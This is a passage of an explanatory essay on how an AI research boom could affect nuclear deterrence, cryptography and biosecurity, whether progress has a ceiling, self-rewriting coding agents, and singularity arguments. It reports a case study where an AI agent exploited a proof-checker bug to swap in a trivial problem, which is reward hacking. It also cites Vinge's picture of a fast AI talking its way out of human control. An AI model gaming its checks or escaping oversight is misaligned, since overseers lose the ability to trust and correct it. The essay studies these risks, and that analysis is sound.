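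The established nuclear powers have plenty of material, but they still have to manufacture a weapon after designing it. In 1963 Glenn Seaborg, who headed the agency that made American nuclear weapons, told the Pentagon that an enlarged version of an existing bomb would not be ready until 1966, even if the president approved it at once. The Soviet team produced the Tsar Bomba in about four months, but it had a whole weapons industry behind it and reused a huge casing that Soviet machine shops had barely managed to make for an abandoned project. AI could shorten the calculations in such a project long before it could shorten the manufacturing.

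### At the weapons laboratories

After the United States stopped test explosions in 1992, its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, came to rely on computer simulation to judge whether its warheads would still work. AI is well suited to this kind of research. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install its reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for scientists at all three laboratories, and that the models would support their work on nuclear security. The company gave no details of any work on warheads, and most such work would be secret.

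Pruet and colleagues interviewed the director of Los Alamos and two of his deputies for their OpenAI paper. They quote one of the three, Pat Fitch, on economic power. Fitch finds it alarming that a rival might keep quiet about its progress, put fusion energy on the grid or develop a $500 electric car, and come to "own the economy of the world".

An episode from 1961 suggests where AI could help with the weapons themselves. Shortly before the Tsar Bomba test, a colleague of the physicist in charge, Andrei Sakharov, concluded that the design would not work. Sakharov disagreed but lacked the mathematical tools to prove that it would, and made some late changes as a precaution. Modern simulation might have settled the disagreement.

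But a simulation is most reliable for weapons similar to those people have already tested. The more an AI's design differed from those weapons, the more its owner would want a test explosion, which rivals would detect. In 1961 Seaborg told President Kennedy that a 100-megaton bomb would need a test to make sure it was reliable. A government that depends on its warheads to deter an attack has good reason to keep an old design it trusts, even if a new one would be better.

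### Finding the submarines

Faster research could matter much more for finding an enemy's weapons. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the military's chief purpose had been to win wars but must now be to avert them (quoted in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*). Nuclear powers try to avert war by keeping a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of their weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. Missile submarines are usually the hardest weapons to find, and Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on them.

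Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress and reached the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles for decades. Before the last of them began its first patrol, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond the level expected when that submarine retired.

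On these figures, the newest submarine would retire around 2080. If scientific progress sped up tenfold, science would reach the level expected for 2080 in 2035. Even a twofold speed-up would get there in 2055, when the submarine should still have 25 years of service left. Any lasting acceleration, even one well short of an intelligence explosion, is therefore a problem for a country whose equipment has to stay hidden for half a century.

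Even a century of research might not make submarines easy to detect. Pruet and colleagues suggest that better superconductors could make it practical to detect the magnetic disturbance from a submarine's metal hull. That disturbance fades with the cube of the distance, so a detector a thousand times as sensitive would work from only ten times as far away, and natural magnetic noise would reduce that range further. An AI could combine faint signals from many kinds of sensor, but people would still have to install the sensors in the sea.

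In a March 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think tank and former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani explained why submarines are hard to find. Winter-Levy pointed out that the search covers tens of millions of square miles and that seawater blocks radar. Only low-frequency sound travels far under water, and the ocean distorts it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Their owners would also respond to any new detection method. They could jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers as decoys, or keep the real ones close to home, where they are easier to protect. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

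An attacker would also have to find every submarine at about the same time, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose ten are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, it has only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. To raise that to 99%, it would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each. A new kind of sensor might succeed or fail against all ten together, which would improve the odds. But the attacker would be risking its cities on a method it had never tried in war. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

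These arguments are strongest if both sides have time to adapt. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of water to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy accepts that such periods could come again. Lalwani says that very rapid AI progress could change the assessment, since a country might gain a new way to detect submarines before its rival could respond. But even with rapid research, the country would still have to install sensors across an ocean.

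### Missile defence and warning time

Finding the submarines would be only part of a disarming strike. According to Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, the attacker would also have to destroy the enemy's missile silos and find its mobile launchers, the trucks that carry missiles around Russia and China. It would have to strike before the enemy could launch on warning, shoot down whatever survived, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that these tasks are physically possible but have been too expensive. If AI cut the cost of developing and making military equipment tenfold by the mid-2030s, a country with a large lead in AI might be able to afford them all.

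Missile defence is Pimpale's clearest example. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to build more missiles than the defender can stop. If AI cut the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. But Pimpale forecasts a tenfold reduction, which would only make an interceptor as expensive as a missile, and a defender usually needs more than one interceptor for each missile. Interceptors stationed in orbit would also spend most of their time over the wrong part of the world.

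Even the tenfold reduction would be hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examined, production made up between 31% and 51% of spending, and the rest went on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that other work for free, the companies' costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold reduction would require much cheaper production too. Pimpale thinks this is possible, because the price of many components is mostly the cost of designing and testing them. An instrument that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost more than $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand. The argument is plausible for satellites and missiles that a country builds in large numbers, but a buyer would still have to pay for the factories, the fuel and the launches.

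An attacker's missile defence would only have to stop the weapons that survived the first strike, which should have destroyed most of the enemy's arsenal. But a defence that stopped 99% of warheads would still, on average, let through two of the 200 that one surviving submarine might carry.

AI might do more to shorten the time leaders have to decide. Pimpale notes that a missile on a low path from a nearby submarine could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. AI-assisted hacking might also delay a warning or make people doubt it. Pimpale adds that precise missiles would allow much smaller warheads with little fallout, and estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands instead of tens of millions. Leaders might find such a strike easier to order, so smaller warheads could be the most dangerous improvement.

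Governments could respond to shorter warning times by giving machines more of the work. Erin Dumbacher, in Foreign Affairs, argues that people must keep control of early-warning systems because AI models can report patterns that are not there and opponents can deceive them. The Arms Control Association, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, supports keeping a human "in the loop" for any decision to launch but considers that insufficient, since governments have not agreed on what the phrase means or how to enforce it. The phrase could include a person who has two minutes to approve an AI's recommendation, which is hardly enough time to check it.

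Two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and they repeated the warning in 2023, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. No country attempted a disarming strike in that time. This may show only that governments are cautious, but deterrence relies on that caution, and an attacker would need to overcome it as well as the technical obstacles.

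### Codes and secrets

Code-breaking would require much less construction. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, the method that now protects most internet traffic, and kept it secret for years before other researchers published it. Pruet and colleagues cite this as the kind of knowledge that a sufficiently capable AI could find on its own. Anyone with a satellite can watch a rival build a fleet or a missile field, but they would see nothing unusual if an AI made such a discovery inside a data centre.

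AI's progress in mathematics makes this concern more serious. Codes are secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed that AI can overturn a widely trusted assumption about how hard a problem is. Replacing a broken code is also slow. In 1994 a mathematician showed how a quantum computer could break common codes, but the US standards agency did not announce a competition for replacements until 2015. That delay did little harm because no quantum computer could yet run the attack, but an attack discovered by AI might run on ordinary computers immediately.

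A country that could read or forge its rival's military messages might disrupt the orders for a retaliatory strike without having to find the rival's submarines. Pruet and colleagues also warn that broken codes could lead to misunderstandings and escalation, because leaders would no longer know which messages to trust. But nuclear powers prepare for the loss of communications. Britain's submarine commanders, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions for what to do if the government has been destroyed, and a rival could not cancel those instructions by breaking codes.

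### Weapons that copy themselves

Every nuclear warhead needs its own fissile material, but computer and biological viruses copy themselves at almost no expense. Ideas therefore matter more for cyber and biological weapons than for nuclear ones, and AI could make a difference there sooner.

A biological attack can also move faster than the defence against it. Chan and colleagues note that viruses spread by themselves, while vaccines are slow to deliver. If infections double every week, an outbreak that starts with 100 people passes 800,000 after thirteen weeks. An AI that designed a vaccine on the first day would save time, but factories might still need most of those weeks to produce it.

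Defenders can do some of the slow work in advance by stockpiling masks and medicines, improving ventilation and building spare vaccine factories. An attacker also needs laboratory skills, and in a trial by Hong and colleagues, mid-2025 AI models gave novices little help with these. A contagious disease is a poor weapon for a state because it can spread back to its own population. That risk is much less of a deterrent to a terrorist group that does not care who dies, and such a group might be able to obtain a pathogen, though not a nuclear weapon.

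Chan and colleagues regard cyberattacks as a partial exception to the defender's disadvantage. Finding a flaw in a program and writing a fix are both digital work, so AI can speed up both. The program's owners must then install the fix. A software company may do this within hours, but a hospital or power station may put it off for months because it can't easily switch off its machines. AI could therefore make well-run organisations safer while leaving slower ones more exposed.

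### A decisive advantage?

All these possibilities support the claim that the leader in AI would gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this claim most forcefully in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. One of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. The American-led coalition defeated one of the world's largest armies in a ground war of 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If AI made military research ten times as fast, a lead of two or three years would be worth as much as the coalition's lead.

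Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would hold "even against nuclear deterrents". He expects better sensors to find submarines, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for every missile. He writes that a lead of a few months might be decisive if progress were fast enough.

The Gulf War is a weak precedent for that part of the claim because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition had also spent decades building its equipment and training people to use it. Two years of very fast research might give a country the designs for such an army, but the country would still have to build and train it. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would speed up the building too.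 His case therefore depends on an industrial explosion as well as an intelligence explosion, except where he relies on hacking alone.

In another essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner compares the step from human-level AI to superintelligence with the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, which multiplied explosive power a thousandfold in seven years. Later history does not help his argument. The United States tested a 10-megaton device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a megaton-range weapon in 1955. According to Wellerstein, Soviet physicists seem to have found the design independently. Earlier, the United States had been the only country with atomic bombs for four years. Neither lead allowed it to dominate the Soviet Union, although in the 1940s the Americans had few bombs and no quick way to deliver them.

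Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that when nuclear powers confront each other, the outcome depends less on which side is stronger than on which cares more and will take the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet there are firm limits on what the United States can force Russia to do. On this view, a country with far better AI could grow much richer than its rivals and win most disputes, but it could not threaten a nuclear power's survival without risking its own.

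Chan and colleagues take the possibility more seriously. They think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, most plausibly in cyberspace. They add that rivals might catch up as the technology spreads, citing a May 2026 estimate that freely available models were four months behind the best. That is a short lead at today's pace, but if progress became ten times as fast and rivals remained four months behind, the lead would equal more than three years of progress at the present rate.

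Fear of a decisive advantage could cause a war even if the advantage never came. Pruet and colleagues describe two countries, one of which is permanently behind in AI. The lagging country has little reason to attack if the leader's advantage grows gradually, because it can live with the result, but it has a strong reason to strike first if it expects a sudden and overwhelming advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases its argument on this danger. In Pruet and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that states would accept neither a rival's complete dominance nor a rival's loss of control over its AI, and that the world therefore needs a new security system.

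In such a standoff, governments would have to act on guesses about AI that even its developers cannot confirm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that both technological progress and countries' beliefs about it affect the nuclear risks they will take. A country that expected to lose its deterrent might build more missiles, put them on higher alert or sabotage its rival's data centres, and it might do so years before anyone could find its submarines. Pimpale doubts that a treaty could prevent this, because the leading country would have nothing to gain from one. But the leader would gain if its rival stopped preparing to attack, so it has a reason to accept limits on satellites, interceptors or military AI while its lead is still small.

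## Is there a ceiling on knowledge and technology?

Nuclear weapons have a practical limit on explosive power per kilogram, and designers came close to it without AI. If AI sped up research in every field, each field might reach a limit of its own. Yet people often describe self-improving AI as "open-ended", which suggests that improvement would never have to stop.

### What "open-ended" could mean

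Open-ended improvement, in the strict sense, means improvement with no foreseeable stopping point. People arguing about AI often switch between that idea and a more modest one, that improvement will go far beyond the present level and then stop. Some sceptics expect a much lower ceiling, near the level of the best human experts.

Technology could improve rapidly even if it has a ceiling, as long as that ceiling is distant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a model in which a century of ordinary progress makes technology about 3.5 times as productive. In that model, a ceiling at ten times today's productivity would leave room for 185 years of progress at today's pace. AI could still fit the first 100 of those years into a decade, though progress would probably slow near the ceiling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also allows for rapid growth that later flattens.

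Even without a ceiling, progress could be slow. A machine whose score rose by one point a year forever would eventually pass any given number, but it would not transform anything quickly.

### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, stresses that even an AI far more capable than people would not be all-knowing or all-powerful. Some of the limits it lists come from physics. By Landauer's principle, for example, erasing one bit of information (a single 0 or 1) releases at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each arithmetic operation, about 240 million times that minimum.

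That comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because a single operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. If energy efficiency improved at that rate, chips would reach the limit in about 30 years. Engineers will probably meet practical obstacles sooner, but better algorithms can get more out of each operation.

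Computation has limits of a different kind, which no amount of energy would remove. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. A system that rewrites its own code may become much faster, but it still cannot solve a problem that no program can solve. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that a single fixed program could simulate a system together with all its rewrites, provided that the outside resources the system draws on stay the same.

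Other problems have solutions but no fast way of finding them. Mathematicians proved in 1981 that the time needed to work out who wins at chess with perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. Genewein and colleagues expect that even a superintelligent AI could not play provably perfect chess, but existing programs already beat every human player without doing so.

Many supposed limits on computation are only conjectures. Most computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Many also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis until AI disproved it in October 2026 by finding a faster method than the hypothesis allowed. A widely shared belief that a problem is hard is therefore weak evidence that AI will never solve it quickly.

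Prediction has limits even where scientists know the laws involved. The weather, for example, is chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's conditions grow into large errors in the forecast. If those errors doubled every two days, measuring a thousand times as precisely would extend forecasts by only about 20 days. The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because errors in its smallest movements grow much faster. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated in 1969 that even the largest weather patterns are predictable only a few weeks ahead. An AI could still help people design buildings that survive storms, even if it couldn't predict when the storms would come.

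Some facts also have to come from observation. Nobody can deduce whether anything lives in the ocean beneath the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. NASA's Europa Clipper probe left Earth in October 2024 and should arrive in 2030, and it will only investigate whether the ocean could support life. A better spacecraft might get there sooner, so in this case the need for observation only delays the answer. But facts that have left no trace, such as the last words of most people who ever lived, can never be recovered.

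These limits are real, but they do not show where technology will stop. Genewein and colleagues concede, for instance, that their list does not settle whether an AI could cure ageing. To rule out a cure, someone would have to show that every possible treatment runs into one of the limits, and nobody has.

### Would AI stop near the human level?

A limit near the best human level would be a more serious obstacle than any physical limit. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop there, at least if one counts what many AI systems can do together. Accordingly, they count AI as superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology.

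Their main reason is that developers can keep adding computing power to an AI but not to a brain. If recent trends in spending, chips and algorithms continued for a decade, developers could run about ten billion copies of a model for every copy they can run now. If spending stopped growing, cheaper computing would still allow about a million copies for every one now. Even if each copy were no cleverer than a person, together they could do research that no human organisation could match.

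Intelligence also has a theoretical maximum, and people are probably nowhere near it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an imaginary agent called AIXI that earns the highest possible average reward across all the tasks a computer could pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run AIXI, but programs with more computing power can approximate it more closely. The known methods need so much extra power for each small gain that they are useless in practice. They show that higher levels of intelligence are possible, but not how fast anyone could reach them.

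The best argument that AI would stop near the human level is that today's models learn mostly from what people have written, so they may be good at recombining human concepts and bad at forming new ones. Genewein and colleagues call this the "abstraction barrier" and credit it to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. They imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with only the science that people knew before Isaac Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to work out general relativity.

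People could not have done that from those books either. More than two centuries passed between Newton's laws and general relativity, and in that time scientists developed new mathematics and made many measurements. The thought experiment therefore compares a model that can only read with a civilisation that could also use telescopes. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed the fairer test of giving an AI only what Einstein knew in the early 1900s and seeing whether it finds general relativity. In 2025 he said that AI could not yet do this. If an AI could pass by running its own experiments, the barrier would slow it down but not set a ceiling.

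Progress might also stall because nobody can tell whether a superhuman answer is right. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which AI agents tried to prove harder and harder conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker and used it to replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. People can fix a bug like that once they know about it, but they might not notice a similar flaw in a test that only a superhuman system could pass. This risk is smaller where success is easy to recognise, as in winning a game or building an engine that uses less fuel.

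### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, one of the best-known defenders of unlimited progress, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they have the right knowledge. He reasons that if some transformation of matter always failed, whatever anyone knew, that regularity would itself be a law of physics. He also expects every solution to raise new problems, which would keep knowledge growing forever.

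Deutsch's argument doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the right knowledge soon, or ever. A cure for every cancer may be physically possible and still take a thousand years to discover. Endless growth in knowledge can also be trivial, since a computer with enough memory can keep calculating new digits of pi. Someone who expects AI to transform technology needs the new knowledge to be useful and to arrive quickly, and the argument doesn't establish that it will do either.

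Deutsch also thinks people are already "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind could understand, just as any ordinary computer with enough time and memory can run any other computer's programs. This counts against the more dramatic visions of superintelligence. An AI might think faster and remember more, but on this view no explanation would be permanently beyond people, who could use machines to extend their own speed and memory.

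The usual reply is that a large enough difference in speed, memory and number amounts to a difference in kind. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce a word. A person with a pencil could in principle do the same arithmetic, but at one operation a second the first word would take about 6,300 years. An AI scientist that worked a hundred times as fast as a person would finish a 40-year career in under five months, and its owner could then copy it along with everything it had learned.

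The proof of the Riemann hypothesis offers some support to both sides. At one line a second, someone would need about 590 eight-hour days to read the original version, but under three to read the shortened one. Deutsch could point out that a good explanation often makes a vast amount of detail manageable. But someone could read every line and still not understand the proof.

Running many copies of an AI helps less than it seems if they all think alike. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) tested 30 AI agents, built on models from one company, on 55 programming tasks. On 23 of the tasks, most of the agents failed, so a majority vote would have been wrong, and there was at least one task that none of them solved. The agents worked separately on the same tasks. A large group that divided up the work or ran different experiments might do much better,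 as human organisations do.

The speed of change depends little on whether the result is called a difference in kind. Millions of tireless universal explainers could transform science even if people could eventually follow everything they found. Deutsch's position is a reason to expect slower change only if AI cannot become an explainer at all. In a 2012 essay, he argued that nobody knew how to write a program that creates new explanations, and that doing so would take a breakthrough in philosophy. Current AI has done more than many people expected without such a breakthrough, but general relativity would still be a good test of whether AI can create new explanations.

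### Novel and learnable

AI researchers give "open-ended" a more technical meaning. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define a system as open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable to an observer who watches it and tries to predict what will come next.

Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting the output at time T after seeing everything up to an earlier time t. The output is novel if, for any fixed t, there is always some later output that is harder to predict than the ones before. It is learnable if seeing more of the history always reduces ℓ(t, T).

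A television that shows random static fails the test because the observer soon learns everything there is to know about static and then sees nothing new. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels also fails, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one. A system that designs better and better aircraft could pass if the observer is an engineering student, but not if the observer is a mouse, which cannot learn from the designs, or an alien who already knows all about aircraft.

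By this definition, AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was open-ended during its training. It kept finding strategies that surprised experts, and people improved their own play by studying them. But it could only play Go. Hughes and colleagues also discuss AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion variations. After about a month of training, it showed little new behaviour, because the tasks were not rich enough and its neural network was too small. They call such a system "finitely open-ended". In 2024 they argued that models trained on a fixed collection of data were general but not open-ended and, drawing on Deutsch, that a superhuman AI would have to create and test its own explanations.

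The definition can show whether a system has run out of new things to produce, but it doesn't measure how much the system is improving. The observer's error could rise from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on forever without reaching 1, so a system could be open-ended even if each increase was smaller than the last. An AI could also stop being open-ended for people while it kept making discoveries, because they could no longer learn from what it produced.

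### A program that rewrites itself

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. In practice such proofs are almost never possible. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and simple software for using it. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive and examines that agent's failures, and the agent then rewrites its own software to fix a weakness. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

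After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had invented better ways to edit files and learned to choose the best of several attempts at a problem. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

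Much of this gain did not depend on self-improvement. In one comparison, the original agent made all the changes, so the improver never got better. Progress soon tapered off, but the score still reached 39%. Improving the improver therefore accounted for 11 of the 30 points gained. The paper leaves open whether the full system would have kept gaining after 80 rounds.

The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. With a newer model, the redesigned software raised the SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, it raised the score by only about one percentage point with either of two other models. Perhaps some of the changes only made up for weaknesses in the model the system had used.

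That model stayed the same throughout, which probably sets a ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare such an agent to a craftsman who can do more as his tools improve but does not become more skilful. If the best possible score with a given model is 80% and the agent has reached 50%, its future gains cannot total more than 30 points, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. Nobody knows where the ceiling is for any real model, but in some cases it may be very close. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes another self-rewriting agent whose software gave no gain over the bare model on reasoning tests, where the score stayed at about 76%.

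Several successors use better search methods. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares different agents' attempts at the same task to find traits worth passing on. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the largest change by letting the system rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. They also tried the system outside programming.

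The system's score on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper rose from 0% to 71%. Part of that gain came from fixing a formatting error, which was the only reason the first agent scored zero. A second test gives better evidence that the system became more skilled at improving agents. After practising on paper review and on training simulated robots, it had to create an agent that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. It reached 63% accuracy within 50 rounds, while the improver without that practice made no progress.

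The practice gave the system a head start, but there is little sign that it raised the ceiling. Over 200 rounds in which the improver could keep changing, the practised system reached 64% and one that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The language models, the tasks, the scoring and the way the system chose which agents to develop all stayed fixed. AI companies change all of these when they build a new model, so the ceiling for a whole company's research could be much higher than for these programs.

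## Would it be a break in history unlike any before?

Even if self-improvement has a ceiling, AI could change the world so much on the way there that historians would treat it as a turning point. People who predict a "singularity" or a break in history can mean at least four things, and each calls for different evidence:

- *A growth break.* The world economy starts growing much faster and keeps it up for decades. Figures for world output would show this.
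- *A trend break.* Some technology suddenly leaps ahead of its earlier trend. The size of the leap is the number of years the old trend would have needed to get there.
- *The end of human direction.* People no longer decide the course of events. The test is whether they could still overrule or shut down the AI systems that make the important decisions.
- *An irreversible change.* People could not return to their earlier way of life even if they wanted to.

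Any of these can happen alone. If growth rose from 3% to 10% a year over half a century, and governments could still slow it, that would be only a growth break. In 1986 physicists found a new class of superconductors that worked at unexpectedly high temperatures. Grace (2015), of the research group AI Impacts, estimated that this leap equaled about 150 years of earlier progress. It was a trend break, but the economy carried on as before and anyone could have ignored the new materials. Human direction could end while growth stayed ordinary if governments and companies gradually let AI make their decisions, though for a while people might still be able to take those decisions back. When sailors and their animals wiped out the dodo in the seventeenth century, the change was irreversible, but hardly anyone noticed.

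Some of these kinds of break have happened before. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) lists a world population of about 4 million in 10,000 BC, around the time farming began, and 170 million in AD 1. Hunting and gathering could not have fed that many people, so farming was an irreversible change as well as a growth break. Only an end to human direction of events would be unprecedented, at least from a human point of view.

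### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered this subject through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann about how technology and human life were changing faster and faster. The acceleration seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. It is unclear which of the two mathematicians chose that phrase.

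In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for example by going to infinity, as some models of self-improvement do. Near an essential singularity, a function never settles towards any value, even infinity, and comes as close as you like to every number. If the term "essential singularity" was chosen deliberately, it suggests an unpredictable future more than an infinitely fast one.

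Ulam's sentence describes an irreversible change that comes from accelerating technology and does not mention intelligent machines. Von Neumann's own writing fits this reading. His 1955 *Fortune* essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, described the world as being in "a rapidly maturing crisis". He argued that new technology no longer suited existing countries and political units. He thought banning the most objectionable inventions would not help, because technologies depend on one another so heavily that only an end to all technological progress would be enough.

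The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave "singularity" its present meaning in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He noted that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge wrote, people would merely get "a glut of technical riches", so a break in growth alone would not have counted as a singularity.

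Vinge argued that animals adapt only at the pace of natural selection, while people can imagine the results of an action before taking it and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could work through such possibilities even faster would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. Vinge therefore objected to Good's picture of a docile machine, and thought that such a mind would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

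Vinge mainly meant the end of human direction, though he also expected a trend break, since the change would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution and might surprise even the researchers who set it off. He did not think the machine had to be wiser than people to escape their control, because someone who thought a million times as fast as their jailers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. But he saw limits to speed, and doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight by living through a thousand years of dog life. The millions of AI researchers that Chan and colleagues describe would at first be superhuman mainly in speed and number, which is the weaker of the two kinds of superhumanity Vinge had in mind.

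### Two million years of growth

The historical argument for another growth break starts from Kremer's model of population. Inventing something costs the same however many people use it. Kremer also assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. For most of history, better technology led to more people but hardly any increase in wealth. A larger population therefore invented more, and then grew faster.

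In Kremer's data, the world's population was growing by 0.06% a year in AD 1, 0.8% in 1900 and 2% in 1960. That alone might be a coincidence, since many things changed over those centuries. The better evidence is that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with more people later had faster technological change.

If the population's growth rate stayed proportional to its size, each doubling would take half as long as the last, and the population would become infinite on a definite date. In the 1960 model that Thorstad cites, that date was Friday 13 November 2026, a day apparently chosen as a joke. But annual population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020, as David Roodman noted that year in an analysis for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

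The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history differently. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides it into eras, each with its own steady growth rate. The table gives the rounded figures from his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. The figures refer to population for foraging and farming, and to economic output for industry.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Number of doublings |
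|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold | 10 by 2008 |

In Hanson's simplest model, a new era begins when a small, fast-growing part of the economy becomes large enough to dominate the rest. Suppose 99.9% of an economy doubles every 15 years and the other 0.1% doubles every year. The whole economy grows 4.8% in the first year, 7% in the sixth and 42% in the eleventh, although neither part has sped up. The change would look sudden to anyone watching only the total, but someone who knew which small sector to watch could have seen it coming for ten years.

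If the next era were 60 to 250 times as fast as the present one, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's article gives a week to a month, apparently because his preferred statistical model puts industry's underlying doubling time at about six years and treats the shift to industry as unfinished. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large after a year, which is far faster growth than even factories that could copy themselves in two years would allow.

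The pattern rests on only two earlier shifts. In Hanson's preferred model, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996 if industry had lasted for as many doublings as farming or foraging did, but it did not. Hanson says only that the history "weakly suggests" another shift within a century.

### How good are the early data?

Both accounts depend on population growth rates from thousands of years before anyone counted people. Hanson's steady growth rate for the whole foraging era is based on three population estimates spread over two million years. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

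A modest error in historical population estimates can make growth seem to speed up when it actually slowed down. By Kremer's figures, the population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and about every 1,140 years from then until 1500. If the population in AD 1 had been 255 million instead of Kremer's 170 million, the doubling time would have been about 1,670 years in the first period and 2,040 in the second, so growth would have slowed down.

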